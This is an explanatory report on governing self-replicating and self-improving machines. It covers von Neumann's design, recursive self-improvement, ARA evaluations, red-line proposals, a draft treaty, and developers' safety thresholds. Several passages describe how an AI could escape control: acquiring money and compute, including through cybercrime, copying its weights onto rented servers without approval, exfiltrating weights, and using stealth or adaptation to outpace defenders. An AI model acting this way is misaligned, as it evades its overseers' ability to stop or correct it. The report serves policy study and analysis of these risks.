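# Self-improving and self-replicating machines: loss of control and governance in cyberspace, on Earth and in space

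## Self-improving and self-replicating machines, and the three domains

A self-replicating machine, or replicator, is a physical device or program that makes a working copy of itself, which can then make further copies. A self-improving machine improves its own abilities or those of the system that succeeds it. Some machines could do both without a person deciding each step. People who think about governing computer networks, the Earth's surface or outer space disagree about whether to prohibit unsupervised copying and improvement, permit them under supervision, rely on ordinary security and liability, or deliberately build such machines for what they could produce.

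Much of the disagreement is about loss of control, a state in which people can no longer reliably stop, correct or direct a system. Replication doesn't necessarily lead to loss of control, since a factory whose robots build more robots stays under control as long as somebody can cut the power. Loss of control doesn't require much intelligence either. A worm, a program that spreads from one computer to the next without a person's help, can escape its author's control while following a few fixed instructions. People could also lose control of a single AI system that never copies itself.

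Machines that can both replicate and improve themselves can adapt to defences. If every copy is identical, a defence that works against one works against all of them. But a copy that can change itself may get around a defence that stopped earlier copies, and its own copies then inherit the change.

### How a machine can copy itself

The theory of self-replicating machines starts with the mathematician John von Neumann in the late 1940s. Living things can reproduce without their offspring becoming simpler. But a machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, which suggests that a machine that builds machines should produce simpler ones, and those simpler ones still. There is also a logical problem, because a machine that builds from a description needs a description of itself. If that description has to contain a description of the description, the series never ends.

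Von Neumann's answer used three devices and a tape:

- The constructor, A, reads a description of any machine and assembles that machine from loose parts in its surroundings.
- The copier, B, duplicates a description without interpreting it.
- The controller, C, switches A and B on in the right order.
- The tape carries a description, written φ(X) for a machine X.

Now let X be the whole assembly, A+B+C. The cycle then runs as follows.

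1. C switches on B, which turns the single tape φ(A+B+C) into two.
2. C switches on A, which works through one tape, uses it up, and builds a new A+B+C.
3. C attaches the remaining tape to the new machine and cuts the pair loose.

The offspring has everything its parent started with. The machine avoids the trap by using the tape in two ways, once as instructions to carry out and once as an object to copy, so the tape doesn't have to describe itself. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of early replicators, identifies this double use as the fundamental feature of the design. With two tapes, the parent ends up with none, so there is still only one complete replicator. If B makes three tapes, the parent keeps one, and there are two complete replicators.

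Biologists later found the same arrangement in cells. *The Algorithmic Origins of Life* (2012) compares the tape with DNA, which cells both copy as a physical structure and read as instructions. The comparison also shows why a controller is needed, since something has to determine whether the blueprint is copied or read at a given moment.

None of the components is a replicator by itself. *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (2026) explains why. The constructor can build another constructor if given the right description, but it doesn't copy the description, so its offspring has nothing to build from. The copier can duplicate any description, but the copier does the work, so the description isn't replicating itself. Similarly, when a person copies a computer file, the operating system does the copying, and the file has not replicated itself in any interesting sense. The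 same is true of an AI model that its developer installs on a thousand servers.

How much a replicator must do for itself therefore depends on its surroundings. A program copied to a new computer already has a constructor available, because the computer will run any suitable instructions it receives, but a robot on bare ground has none. Von Neumann insisted that it made no sense to call an automaton reliable or fast without saying what environment it operates in.

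His own worked example was set in a very convenient environment, an infinite grid of square cells, each in one of 29 states. According to *From Idea to Reality*, a single machine with its tape would have filled about 200,000 cells, far more than the computers of the day could simulate. The first implementation, which was simplified, came some forty years later. The design has no fuel supply and no means of repair, and any damage from outside could stop it. It proves that self-replication involves no logical contradiction, but it solves almost none of the engineering problems.

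### From copying to improving

Von Neumann wanted the machine to make more than copies of itself, so he added a fourth device, D, which could be anything useful, and put its description on the tape with the others. The machine then makes a D each time it reproduces. *From Idea to Reality* calls this a maker-replicator, a general-purpose factory that also builds factories. Von Neumann also considered random errors on the tape. An error in the description of A, B or C usually leaves the offspring sterile, but an error in the description of D gives a machine that still reproduces, makes something slightly different, and passes the change on to its descendants. The scheme therefore allows for evolution. He concluded that below some minimum number of parts, each generation of machines must be simpler than the last, and that above it, machines can build others at least as complex as themselves.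 He guessed that the minimum was in the millions but admitted that he had no good estimate.

Heritable change of this kind is blind, and an early experiment showed that it may produce only limited adaptation. In 1953 Nils Aall Barricelli, a visiting researcher in von Neumann's group at Princeton, began running what *From Idea to Reality* describes as the first computer experiments in artificial evolution. His replicators were whole numbers on a strip of squares. In the simplest version, which he had worked through by hand, each number copied itself a set distance along the strip, and collisions produced mutations. The numbers adapted to their environment but then stopped developing, and Barricelli complained that they would never become more than plain numbers, however many mutations occurred. More elaborate groups, with parasites among them, appeared only after he changed the rules so that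 numbers could reproduce only with the help of others. In 1959 and 1960 he made the groups compete at a simple board game. Play improved somewhat in several runs but not in others, and in at least one a parasite spoiled its host's progress.

A machine that understands its own design could improve it without blind search. The British statistician I. J. Good (1962) imagined educating a machine, teaching it how it was built and asking it to design a larger and more economical one. He gave the idea its lasting form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), which later writers usually date to 1965. His argument, reproduced in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, begins by supposing that a machine can far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines, which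 could design still better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Shorter quotations omit Good's condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. He also thought it more probable than not that such a machine would exist before the end of the twentieth century, which did not happen.

Good's loop is called recursive self-improvement, in which each improved version is better at making the next improvement. Popular accounts tend to leave out the recursion. Insurance Business' *Could AI actually escape human control?*, for example, defines the idea as AI systems improving their own capabilities with little human input. A system could fit that definition and still gain less from every round until it stopped improving. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, use a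 finer scale from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. At the lowest level, a program changes its own code without getting better at anything. At the middle level, a system gets better at its tasks while its method of improvement stays fixed, which leads to diminishing returns. At the highest level, the method itself improves. They place virtually all current language models (the AI models behind chatbots) and the agents built on them at the middle level. An agent is an AI model connected to tools so that it can carry out many steps towards a goal.

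Zhang and colleagues also connect von Neumann's problem to Good's by replacing the constructor with a simulator. Their program holds a description of itself, runs that description for a limited number of steps, scores the result and edits the description accordingly. Kleene's second recursion theorem, a standard result about computable functions, guarantees that there are programs that can work on their own source code in this way. They conjecture that only a system with this kind of access to its own workings can keep improving itself without outside help, and they find no evidence that current models have such access.

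The theorem supports only the existence claim, as they acknowledge. The conjecture also leaves open a route that looks practical enough. An agent doesn't need a complete description of itself to rewrite part of its own software, try the new version on an external test and keep what works. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang and colleagues discuss, improves in roughly this way. Its reliance on outside benchmarks counts against it only if the question is whether it could keep improving entirely on its own.

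### Autonomous replication and adaptation

Copying and changing met in a single concept in 2023, when researchers needed something to test AI models for. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models and was formerly called ARC Evals, proposed "autonomous replication and adaptation", or ARA. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, count an AI system as capable of ARA to the extent that it can do all of the following by itself:

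- make money, whether by freelance work or by cybercrime;
- turn money or other resources into more computing power;
- install its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and supporting software on new systems, and make improvements to itself;
- recognise that a strategy has failed and adopt another.

The authors deliberately left breaking out of the developer's computers off the list because they wanted a threshold that would still be meaningful if the weights were stolen or leaked. They were concerned less with any single copy than with what a large population of copies might do. Thousands or millions of copies running for years could earn money, buy more computers, tune themselves and perhaps train more capable successors, so a test of what one copy can do today would be a poor measure of the eventual risk.

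Kinniment and colleagues tested four agents, built on the GPT-4 and Claude models of early 2023, on twelve tasks that they considered easier than ARA. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. Those results are now out of date, and the researchers warned at the time that their tests could not rule out ARA in near-future agents. Their definition is still used, though others have interpreted it differently. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), which reports its own replication experiments, notes that Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, puts more weight on offensive skills such as exploiting software flaws and deceiving people. A model could do well on one version of ARA and badly on the other, so any claim that a model can or cannot replicate autonomously should include the definition used.

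### Growth and extinction

If nothing gets in the way, a population of replicators grows by doubling:

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/T)

N₀ is the number of replicators at the start, N(t) the number after a time t, and T the doubling time. Twenty doublings multiply any population by about a million. They take just under three weeks if T is one day and twenty years if T is one year, which gives governments time to notice. The formula assumes that T never changes, but in practice replicators run short of computers, materials or energy, or people start removing them.

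The reproduction number, R, a measure borrowed from epidemiology, is the average number of working copies each copy makes before it is removed. A population can grow only if R is above 1. Von Neumann's machine with two tapes has an R of at most 1, because each parent can equip only one offspring.

If each of a program's attempts to copy itself succeeds independently with probability 0.33, and defenders remove each copy after two attempts, R is 2 × 0.33 = 0.66. A hundred copies then produce 66 new ones on average, those produce about 44, and eventually none are left. Starting from a single copy, the average total is about three, including the original.

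Suppose the defenders are slower, so that each copy gets four attempts. R is now 4 × 0.33 = 1.32 and growth is possible, with the average population doubling about every two and a half generations. Even so, about 45% of lines started by one copy still die out. The founder fails four times in a row with probability 0.67⁴, or about 20%, and many lines that survive this first hurdle fail a little later, while they still have only a few members. The exact chance of extinction, q, is the smallest solution of

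q = (0.67 + 0.33q)⁴

because a line dies out when each of the founder's four attempts either fails or starts a line that itself dies out. Numbers change the picture quickly. If ten copies start out independently, the chance that all ten lines die out is about 0.03%.

Defenders can lower R by making each attempt less likely to succeed or by removing copies sooner, while a self-improving replicator can raise it. With two attempts per copy, the program needs a success rate above 0.5 to grow, and its rate is 0.33. Its line will die out unless one of the few copies finds a change that raises the rate above 0.5 before it is removed. That copy's descendants can then multiply. This possibility is why adaptation is a concern and why even short-lived outbreaks are worth studying. The calculation simplifies by treating attempts as independent, when one software patch can defeat every copy at once and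 one new technique can work on every unpatched machine.

### Cyberspace, geospace and space

How easily a replicator gets its R above 1 depends largely on where it is. Jayshree Pandya, whom Cognitive World lists as founder and chief executive of Risk Group, wrote about technological risk across "cyberspace, geospace and space" in essays of about 2019. One of them, *The Troubling Trajectory of Technological Singularity*, appeared on Forbes in February 2019, and the futurist Gerd Leonhard (2019) recommended it to his readers. In the essay, which Cognitive World hosts in full, Pandya asks how humans will keep up with superintelligent machines and what people want as a species. Pandya doesn't forecast dates or discuss self-replicating machines there, so this report uses only the division into domains.

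Cyberspace means computers, networks and the software that runs on them. Geospace has two meanings. In space physics, it is the region of space near the Earth, including the upper atmosphere and the zone that the Earth's magnetic field dominates. Pandya doesn't define the term, but she clearly means something else, since her August 2019 essay on cyber warfare lists geospace beside "aquaspace", space and cyberspace. This report uses geospace in her sense but includes the sea, so it means the physical world at the Earth's surface. Space is everything beyond that, and machines there already work with less supervision than most on the ground. Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that onboard AI can let a spacecraft schedule its own functions without round-the-clock human input.

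Pandya argued in the August essay that the boundaries between these domains were blurring, and that seems right for replicators. A satellite runs software, and so would a self-copying factory, so a program spreading through networks could end up directing physical machines. The domains still differ because a replicator in cyberspace has a ready-made constructor in every computer, while one on the ground or in space has to bring or build its own. A physical machine's closure is the share of its own parts, by mass, that it can produce, and somebody has to supply the rest.

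| Domain | What is copied | What a copy needs | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace | A program; for an AI agent, its weights and supporting software | A computer able to run it, a network connection, and money or unauthorised access | Patches, closed accounts, removal of copies, scarcity of computers large enough for big models |
| Geospace | A physical machine and its control software | Raw materials, energy, working space, and every part the machine cannot make | Manufacturing time, wear, imported parts such as chips, people who can reach it and cut its supplies |
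| Space | A physical machine and its control software, beginning with a first one launched from Earth | Material from the Moon, asteroids or other bodies, a power source, and parts shipped from Earth | Launch costs, long supply lines, radiation, and repairs that nobody is nearby to make |

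## The case for prohibiting unsupervised copying and improvement

Supporters of a prohibition would forbid machines to copy or improve themselves unless a person has agreed to it. They argue that even if most replicators did no serious harm, the worst cases would be very hard to undo. They also argue that these cases could develop faster than governments can negotiate, so the rule has to be in place beforehand.

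Ending an outbreak for good means removing every working copy, because a single survivor can start it again. An outbreak with an R below 1 dies out, but nobody knows a new replicator's R in advance. Published AI models are already hard to take back, even though people do all the copying. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that between 50 and 100 models had been trained above their proposed limit by mid-2025. Developers have published the weights of many of these models, and the researchers accept that no treaty could stop people from using them.

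Replicators could also multiply much faster than governments can negotiate. The United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026 and scheduled the second for May 2027, according to dpa-AFX's *At UN Summit UN Chief Calls For Far-reaching, Worldwide Controls On AI*. A population of replicators that doubled once a month would grow about a thousandfold between the two meetings. That doubling time is hypothetical, and the strength of this part of the argument depends on the evidence that such growth is possible.

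The claim that rules are easier to agree on in advance is the weakest of the three. It has some logic, because nobody has to give up a replicator that doesn't exist yet. The chief executive of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety social enterprise, told the Seoul AI summit in 2024 that high stakes and great uncertainty were reasons to agree early on red lines, meaning capabilities or acts to forbid whatever their benefits. Scher and colleagues cite the protocol against blinding laser weapons as a ban on a technology that was still new. But the treaties on chemical weapons, landmines and ozone-depleting chemicals, which campaigners for AI red lines also cite, all came after people had seen the harm.

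### Joy's call for relinquishment

Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, gave the best-known early version of the argument in *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy 2000). He worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because their products might reproduce. A bomb explodes once, he wrote, but "one bot can become many, and quickly get out of control". Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, but he expected the new technologies to require only knowledge.

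Joy rejected other responses. The nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler had proposed a kind of immune system for the biosphere, made of machines that would find and destroy dangerous replicators. Joy replied that such a shield might attack the biosphere itself. He also argued that moving into space would not help if people took the problem with them. The remaining option he saw was what he called relinquishment, which meant not developing the most dangerous technologies and not pursuing some of the knowledge behind them.

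His precedent was the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries. By his account, the government realised that the weapons would take enormous effort to create but others could then easily copy them. The same reasoning applies to any replicator, since the work of building the first one makes it easy for others to have their own. The precedent is less encouraging about compliance, because the Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then ran a large secret weapons programme.

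Two of Joy's judgements now look wrong. He thought that molecular assemblers, tiny machines that could build almost anything, were quite likely within twenty years, but they did not arrive. He also treated replication on computer networks as a nuisance that could at worst disable a machine or bring down a network, whereas most of today's proposals for a ban are about software.

Joy's critics at the time objected more to his remedy than to his worry. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, argued that the technologies were inevitable and should be handled through ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. Brown and Duguid (2001), in *Don't Count Society Out*, accepted that self-replication posed a profound challenge but thought that Joy had left out how society shapes a technology as it develops. Joy himself saw a practical difficulty, writing that checking that people have given something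 up is as hard as telling the forbidden activity from legitimate ones.

### From Beijing to the United Nations

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists applied the idea to AI at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in Beijing. Their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposed that an AI system should need "explicit human approval and assistance" to copy or improve itself. This covered both exact copies and new AI systems "of similar or greater abilities". The other red lines concerned power seeking, help with weapons of mass destruction, serious cyberattacks, and deception about any of these.

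They put the burden of proof on developers and wanted countries to make market access depend on compliance. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an account of the meeting, reports that senior Chinese officials were enthusiastic about the statement, though that does not mean they adopted it. In a follow-up in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, participants in the dialogues asked developers to show their own national authorities that their systems would not cross the red lines.

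In September 2025, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the UN General Assembly. They asked governments to reach an international agreement, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. One of the organisers' example red lines would prohibit AI systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". However, the campaign doesn't endorse any specific red line, so signatories may not support this one.

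The organisers have since held six workshops in five countries, and they report that loss of control came up at every one. However, *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), The Future Society's report on one of these workshops, cautions that participants did not all agree on its specific red lines.

Governments disagree more. Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reported that in September 2026 President Trump told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI. The next day, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the Security Council for international safety standards. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reported that France wanted an international framework and China wanted stronger regulation and cross-border cooperation, but the United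 States opposed a global regulator.

On 24 September the two organisers joined a third group in AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), which urges countries to limit recursive self-improvement. A year earlier, their campaign had avoided calling for any particular limit. With less than three months left and the American government opposed, an enforceable agreement by the end of 2026 looks very unlikely.

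### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues belong to the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and their draft is much more detailed than either list of red lines. They want the United States and China to lead a coalition that halts, perhaps for decades, progress towards superintelligence, which is AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They would stop before AI can automate AI research, because after that point governments would have to control what existing models do as well as the training of new ones.

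The draft measures training in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations a computer performs. Four articles matter most for self-improvement:

- Under Article I, states promise not to develop superintelligence and not to permit activities that "materially advance" towards it.
- Article II defines a training run as any computation that optimises a model's parameters, with no exception for runs that a machine starts. If anyone exceeds the limits without authorisation, the coalition presumes that the aim is superintelligence, so nobody has to prove intent.
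- Article IV prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and further training of existing models above 10²³. Above 10²², developers must submit their code and data, use only techniques on an approved list, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The coalition's technical body also approves in advance a set of small changes that developers may make during the run. It can exempt activities it considers safe, or presume approval for them.
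- Article VIII restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, training spread across unmonitored sites, and more efficient AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, remains free.

Limits on computing power would not work for long on their own. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today would need less than 10²² in a little over four years and would drop below the monitoring threshold. The research restrictions are meant to prevent this.

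The draft is weaker on improvements that don't change a model's parameters. An agent that rewrites the software around a fixed model, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does, doesn't carry out a training run. The commentary on Article VIII extends the research ban to algorithms for running models, but inspectors might never notice such work. Scher and colleagues concede that detecting the training of a new model is much easier than detecting dangerous research by an existing one. In August 2025 they thought this mattered less because existing models did not obviously seem capable of contributing much. AI systems have since taken on more of their developers' research, so the difficulty of detecting it matters more now.

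Arguing for a treaty also requires more than showing that superintelligence is dangerous. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) examines the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book that Scher and colleagues take as their starting point. It finds that the book explains why superintelligence would be catastrophic much more thoroughly than why a treaty is the best remedy and why governments need one now. Scher and colleagues address both points about the treaty. They argue that delay lets AI chips spread and gives states time to build secret facilities. They also admit that their plan would sacrifice useful AI, create powers that governments could abuse, and require political will that doesn't exist.

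### What counts as a machine copying or improving itself

When demand rises, cloud software routinely copies AI models onto more servers, often without anybody watching. Developers also use AI to write the code that trains its successors. A ban on all of this would shut down much of the industry, but a broad exemption could leave very little to prohibit.

The word "itself" doesn't solve the problem. In the cloud example, the service makes the copies and the model has no part in the decision. If an agent instead uses its employer's account to order another server and has the service install the agent's weights there, the service still does the copying, but the agent decided to make the copy. That decision is the difference between the two cases. Every software replicator relies on a computer to do the copying, so a definition that required the machine to do everything would cover none of them.

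That is the best reason for making human approval the dividing line. Requiring a person to approve each copy also limits growth directly. A machine whose numbers double daily would produce about a million copies in twenty days, but a reviewer who approves 50 a day would allow only 1,000 in that time.

Much then depends on whose approval counts. A criminal who releases a self-copying program has explicitly approved of what it does. The Beijing scientists' requirement of human "assistance" closes part of this loophole, because the program's later copies would also need someone's help. The organisers of the Global Call left "assistance" out of their example. Scher and colleagues close more of the loophole for training by requiring approval from inspectors rather than from the machine's owner.

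Both lists of red lines also concern what a system can do. Installing a model on a server is ordinary computer administration, so a rule against having that skill would also prohibit useful systems that never copy themselves. It makes more sense to judge whether a system, given its permissions and controls, could copy itself without approval. Whether developers could prove the answer depends on whether they can build reliable limits.

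Improvement is harder to define than copying. The Beijing wording covers a successor of similar or greater ability but not a smaller, weaker one, which might spread more easily because it runs on cheaper computers. The word "significantly" in the Global Call exempts minor fixes, but the Call sets no threshold. Anthony Ohemeng-Boamah, writing in the Mail & Guardian, would forbid recursive self-improvement, as opposed to human-led retraining, until people can reliably limit its computing resources and autonomy. That distinction is clear in extreme cases but much less clear when a model writes most of the training code and an engineer only skims it before starting the run.

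Both lists also apply only to AI systems. They would not cover an ordinary computer worm or a self-copying factory run by simple, fixed software, although Joy's argument does cover the factory.

### Whether one approval can cover a whole programme

Suppose a chief executive signs a single page authorising an agent to improve itself for a month. If that is enough, the agent can make thousands of changes that nobody has seen, and the ban stops only companies that forget to sign. If a person must approve every change instead, the reviewers will probably start approving things they haven't read. The texts give different answers in this case and in some simpler ones:

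| Case | IDAIS | *Global Call for AI Red Lines* example | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud software starts more copies of an existing model | Allowed, since the model isn't copying itself | Allowed for the same reason | Allowed, with monitoring of large groups of chips |
| An engineer reviews and runs training code that a model wrote for its successor | Allowed | Allowed | Depends on the size of the run and the methods |
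| An agent improves itself for a month under one signature | Doubtful, since nobody assists it | Allowed if one signature counts as authorisation | Depends on the computation and methods, whoever signed |
| An agent installs its weights on a rented server without asking | Forbidden | Forbidden | Outside the clauses on training and research |

The approval procedure in Article IV suggests a workable compromise, in which permission covers only what the applicant has described beforehand. A permit for copying could set the maximum number of copies, where they may run, when they must stop and who can shut them down. Such a permit could easily cover a cloud service that may start up to 500 copies on its owner's servers, or an agent that splits a task among ten temporary copies, provided the agent can't raise the limit itself. A permit for improvement could specify the methods, the amount of computation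 and the points at which work must stop for review.

Recursive self-improvement is hard to fit into such a permit because the system is supposed to find better methods of improvement, which nobody can list in advance. The ban would therefore allow tuning by known methods and forbid the recursive part. Supporters of prohibition would be content with that, though it would also give up whatever the new methods could have achieved. A looser permit might let the system propose a new method and wait for a decision. This is close to ordinary licensing, except that under a prohibition the reviewers would have to refuse whenever they couldn't tell whether the method was safe.

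## The case for allowing them under thresholds, audits and supervision

Supporters of supervised development share much of the worry behind a prohibition, but they would allow some work that nobody can yet prove safe. A model that is good at AI research could help build a system that nobody controls, but it could also help people learn how to control one. These supporters would let the work continue, measure what each new system can do, and require stronger safeguards as measured capabilities increase.

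Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that refusing to build it would either forgo such benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) argues that AI carries no fixed probability of disaster, because the odds depend on how carefully developers train and inspect their models and whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong.

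The prediction about diseases comes from the head of a company that sells the technology, but the argument can be made without it. The argument does require that people be able to measure a danger before it arrives, which supporters of a ban doubt.

### From a dangerous ability to a required safeguard

METR proposed the general scheme in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted twelve developers that had published such a policy. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) sets out roughly the following procedure.

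1. Staff work out how a model could cause severe harm and identify the smallest set of abilities it would need. Google calls this a critical capability level.
2. They test each new frontier model for those abilities before its first external release, giving it the tools and computing power that a determined user might add.
3. Each level has an alert threshold. When a model reaches the alert, staff study it more closely and draw up a response plan.
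4. They tighten security around the weights and add controls on use, such as monitoring.
5. If the model has reached the critical level, they also write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. A governance body inside the company decides whether to accept it.

The alert has to come early because models improve between tests. Suppose an ability doubles every four months and the company tests for it every six. The ability can grow by a factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, between tests, so the alert must go off at roughly a third of the dangerous level. If the doubling time then falls to two months, the factor becomes 8 and an alert set at that level comes too late. Automated AI research is hard to manage this way because a model that succeeds at it shortens the doubling time.

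Anthropic's original 2023 policy required a sixfold buffer between what its tests covered and the dangerous level. A year later Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish such a buffer, and it dropped the figure because nobody could predict the right margin with confidence. By February 2026 it found it hard to rule out that a model had crossed its threshold for AI research, and said that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

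Google judges how much its models can speed up AI research by looking at progress in its own laboratories as well as test scores. It doesn't expect outsiders to try harder at this than its own staff, so its rate of progress is good evidence of what the models can do. This makes it less reliant on artificial tests, but the evidence appears only after the acceleration has begun.

### Thresholds for automated research

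Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2* dates from April 2025, and Google published version 3.1 of its own framework in April 2026. The security levels in the table come from the research organisation RAND's five-level scale, on which higher levels protect model weights against better-equipped thieves.

| Developer | Threshold | Planned response |
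|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models that could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at up to five times the cost, or "double the rate of progress" with AI as a plausible main cause | Ambitious security projects, logs of all critical development work, alignment tests, and risk reports with outside review |
| OpenAI, High | Help equal to a capable mid-career research engineer for every OpenAI researcher | Tighter security controls |
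| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research agent, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time needed in 2024, sustained for several months | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google, acceleration | AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" because of the model | RAND level 3 |
| Google, automation | A model that can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" on improving AI, at comparable cost | RAND level 4, which Google says the whole field must adopt |

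Anthropic's acceleration threshold is demanding because it requires the rate of progress to double. If training normally becomes nine times more effective in a year, doubling the rate means two years' growth in one, or 9 × 9 = 81 times. Researchers who get twice as much done may fall well short of that. The trend must also look likely to accelerate further. Anthropic's July revision excludes cases where AI tools speed up research but other factors keep overall progress level. That makes sense if the aim is to detect runaway improvement, but it means Anthropic could come to depend on AI for most of its research without reaching the threshold.

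OpenAI's threshold, a fivefold speed-up, is higher still. At that pace, seven months of work brings almost three years of progress. This is the main complaint in *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, which also points out that OpenAI never defines "several months" and decides for itself whether it has crossed the line. Of the risk categories OpenAI tracked for GPT-5.5, only self-improvement had no outside evaluators. The test for a superhuman research agent could give an earlier warning, but it also depends on OpenAI's judgement.

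Google sets no figure for "substantially". The review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes the new version as an improvement but finds that it still relies on internal judgement, with little outside accountability.

### Where replication went

Replication used to be more prominent in AI companies' safety policies. Under Anthropic's first policy, autonomous replication and adaptation triggered stronger safeguards. In October 2024 the company turned this trigger into a "checkpoint", which only prompted further tests and preparation, because it no longer thought the abilities it had listed justified the stricter standard. An Anthropic policy from that period used the ability to do software tasks lasting two to eight hours as an early sign of both automated research and replication. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy has no separate threshold for replication. Google DeepMind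 (2024) included a category for autonomy in its first framework but has since dropped it. OpenAI lists autonomous replication as a research category, meaning it studies the risk but has not tied a level of ability to required safeguards.

A model that can install a copy of itself is not very dangerous if its operators notice and delete the copy, so the ability to escape notice may matter more than the ability to copy. Google has defined a capability level for this, which a model reaches when it is stealthy and aware enough of its situation that Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Google also treats the risk that a model might smuggle out its own weights as a security problem, to be met with the same defences as theft.

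Still, a model could become able to keep a growing number of copies of itself running without crossing any threshold written for that ability. Developers would have to catch it with thresholds for other risks, such as stealth, cyberattack or sabotage.

The frameworks also restrict companies' internal work less than their releases, although self-improvement would probably begin internally. Google requires controls on use before an external release or a "high-risk" internal one, but not before further development. After deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, Anthropic allows itself 30 days to publish an analysis, which is a long time if the model is already working on its successor.

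### What happened when Anthropic met its threshold

In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's prospectus of 10 November, which bases the finding on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's newest released model, is dated 9 November and gives the company's uncertain judgement that this model had not met the threshold. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because the policy counts acceleration that Anthropic expects as well as acceleration it has observed.

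METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), an outside assessment published five days earlier, agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the research threshold. If the company's overall progress has met the threshold but no model in the report has, Anthropic could argue that the requirement doesn't yet apply. The policy would be clearer if a finding about overall progress also triggered the review.

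Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 employees to safety projects, on top of dozens it had already moved. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models. Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the delay.

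OpenAI had faced something similar over cyberattack skills in August, when it concluded that it could not rule out that its forthcoming Astra model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said that this finding and a recent security incident had made stronger safeguards during training more urgent, and it paused some training for two weeks. So thresholds can change what companies do, at least for a few weeks. The harder test is whether a company would respect a threshold if doing so meant falling behind its competitors.

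### Why Anthropic no longer promises to stop alone

The main objection to supervision by company policy is that the company can rewrite it. Anthropic's October 2024 policy kept a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. In February 2026 the company replaced it with plans for itself and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

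Anthropic's reason is that the public faces the combined risk from all developers. If one careful company stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research on advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but said it was likely enough to prepare for.

The new policy promises a delay in two situations:

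- Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. Anthropic will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

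That leaves out the case in which Anthropic is level with a competitor whose precautions are poor. This case is fairly likely, and it is where a promise would matter most. By Mathur's account, Amodei puts the leading American companies only a few months apart, so clear evidence of a long lead will be hard to find.

Since April the policy has stated that Anthropic remains free to pause in any circumstances, and the delay in November shows it will sometimes do so. But outsiders can't base plans on that freedom or make the company use it. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei described the new measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

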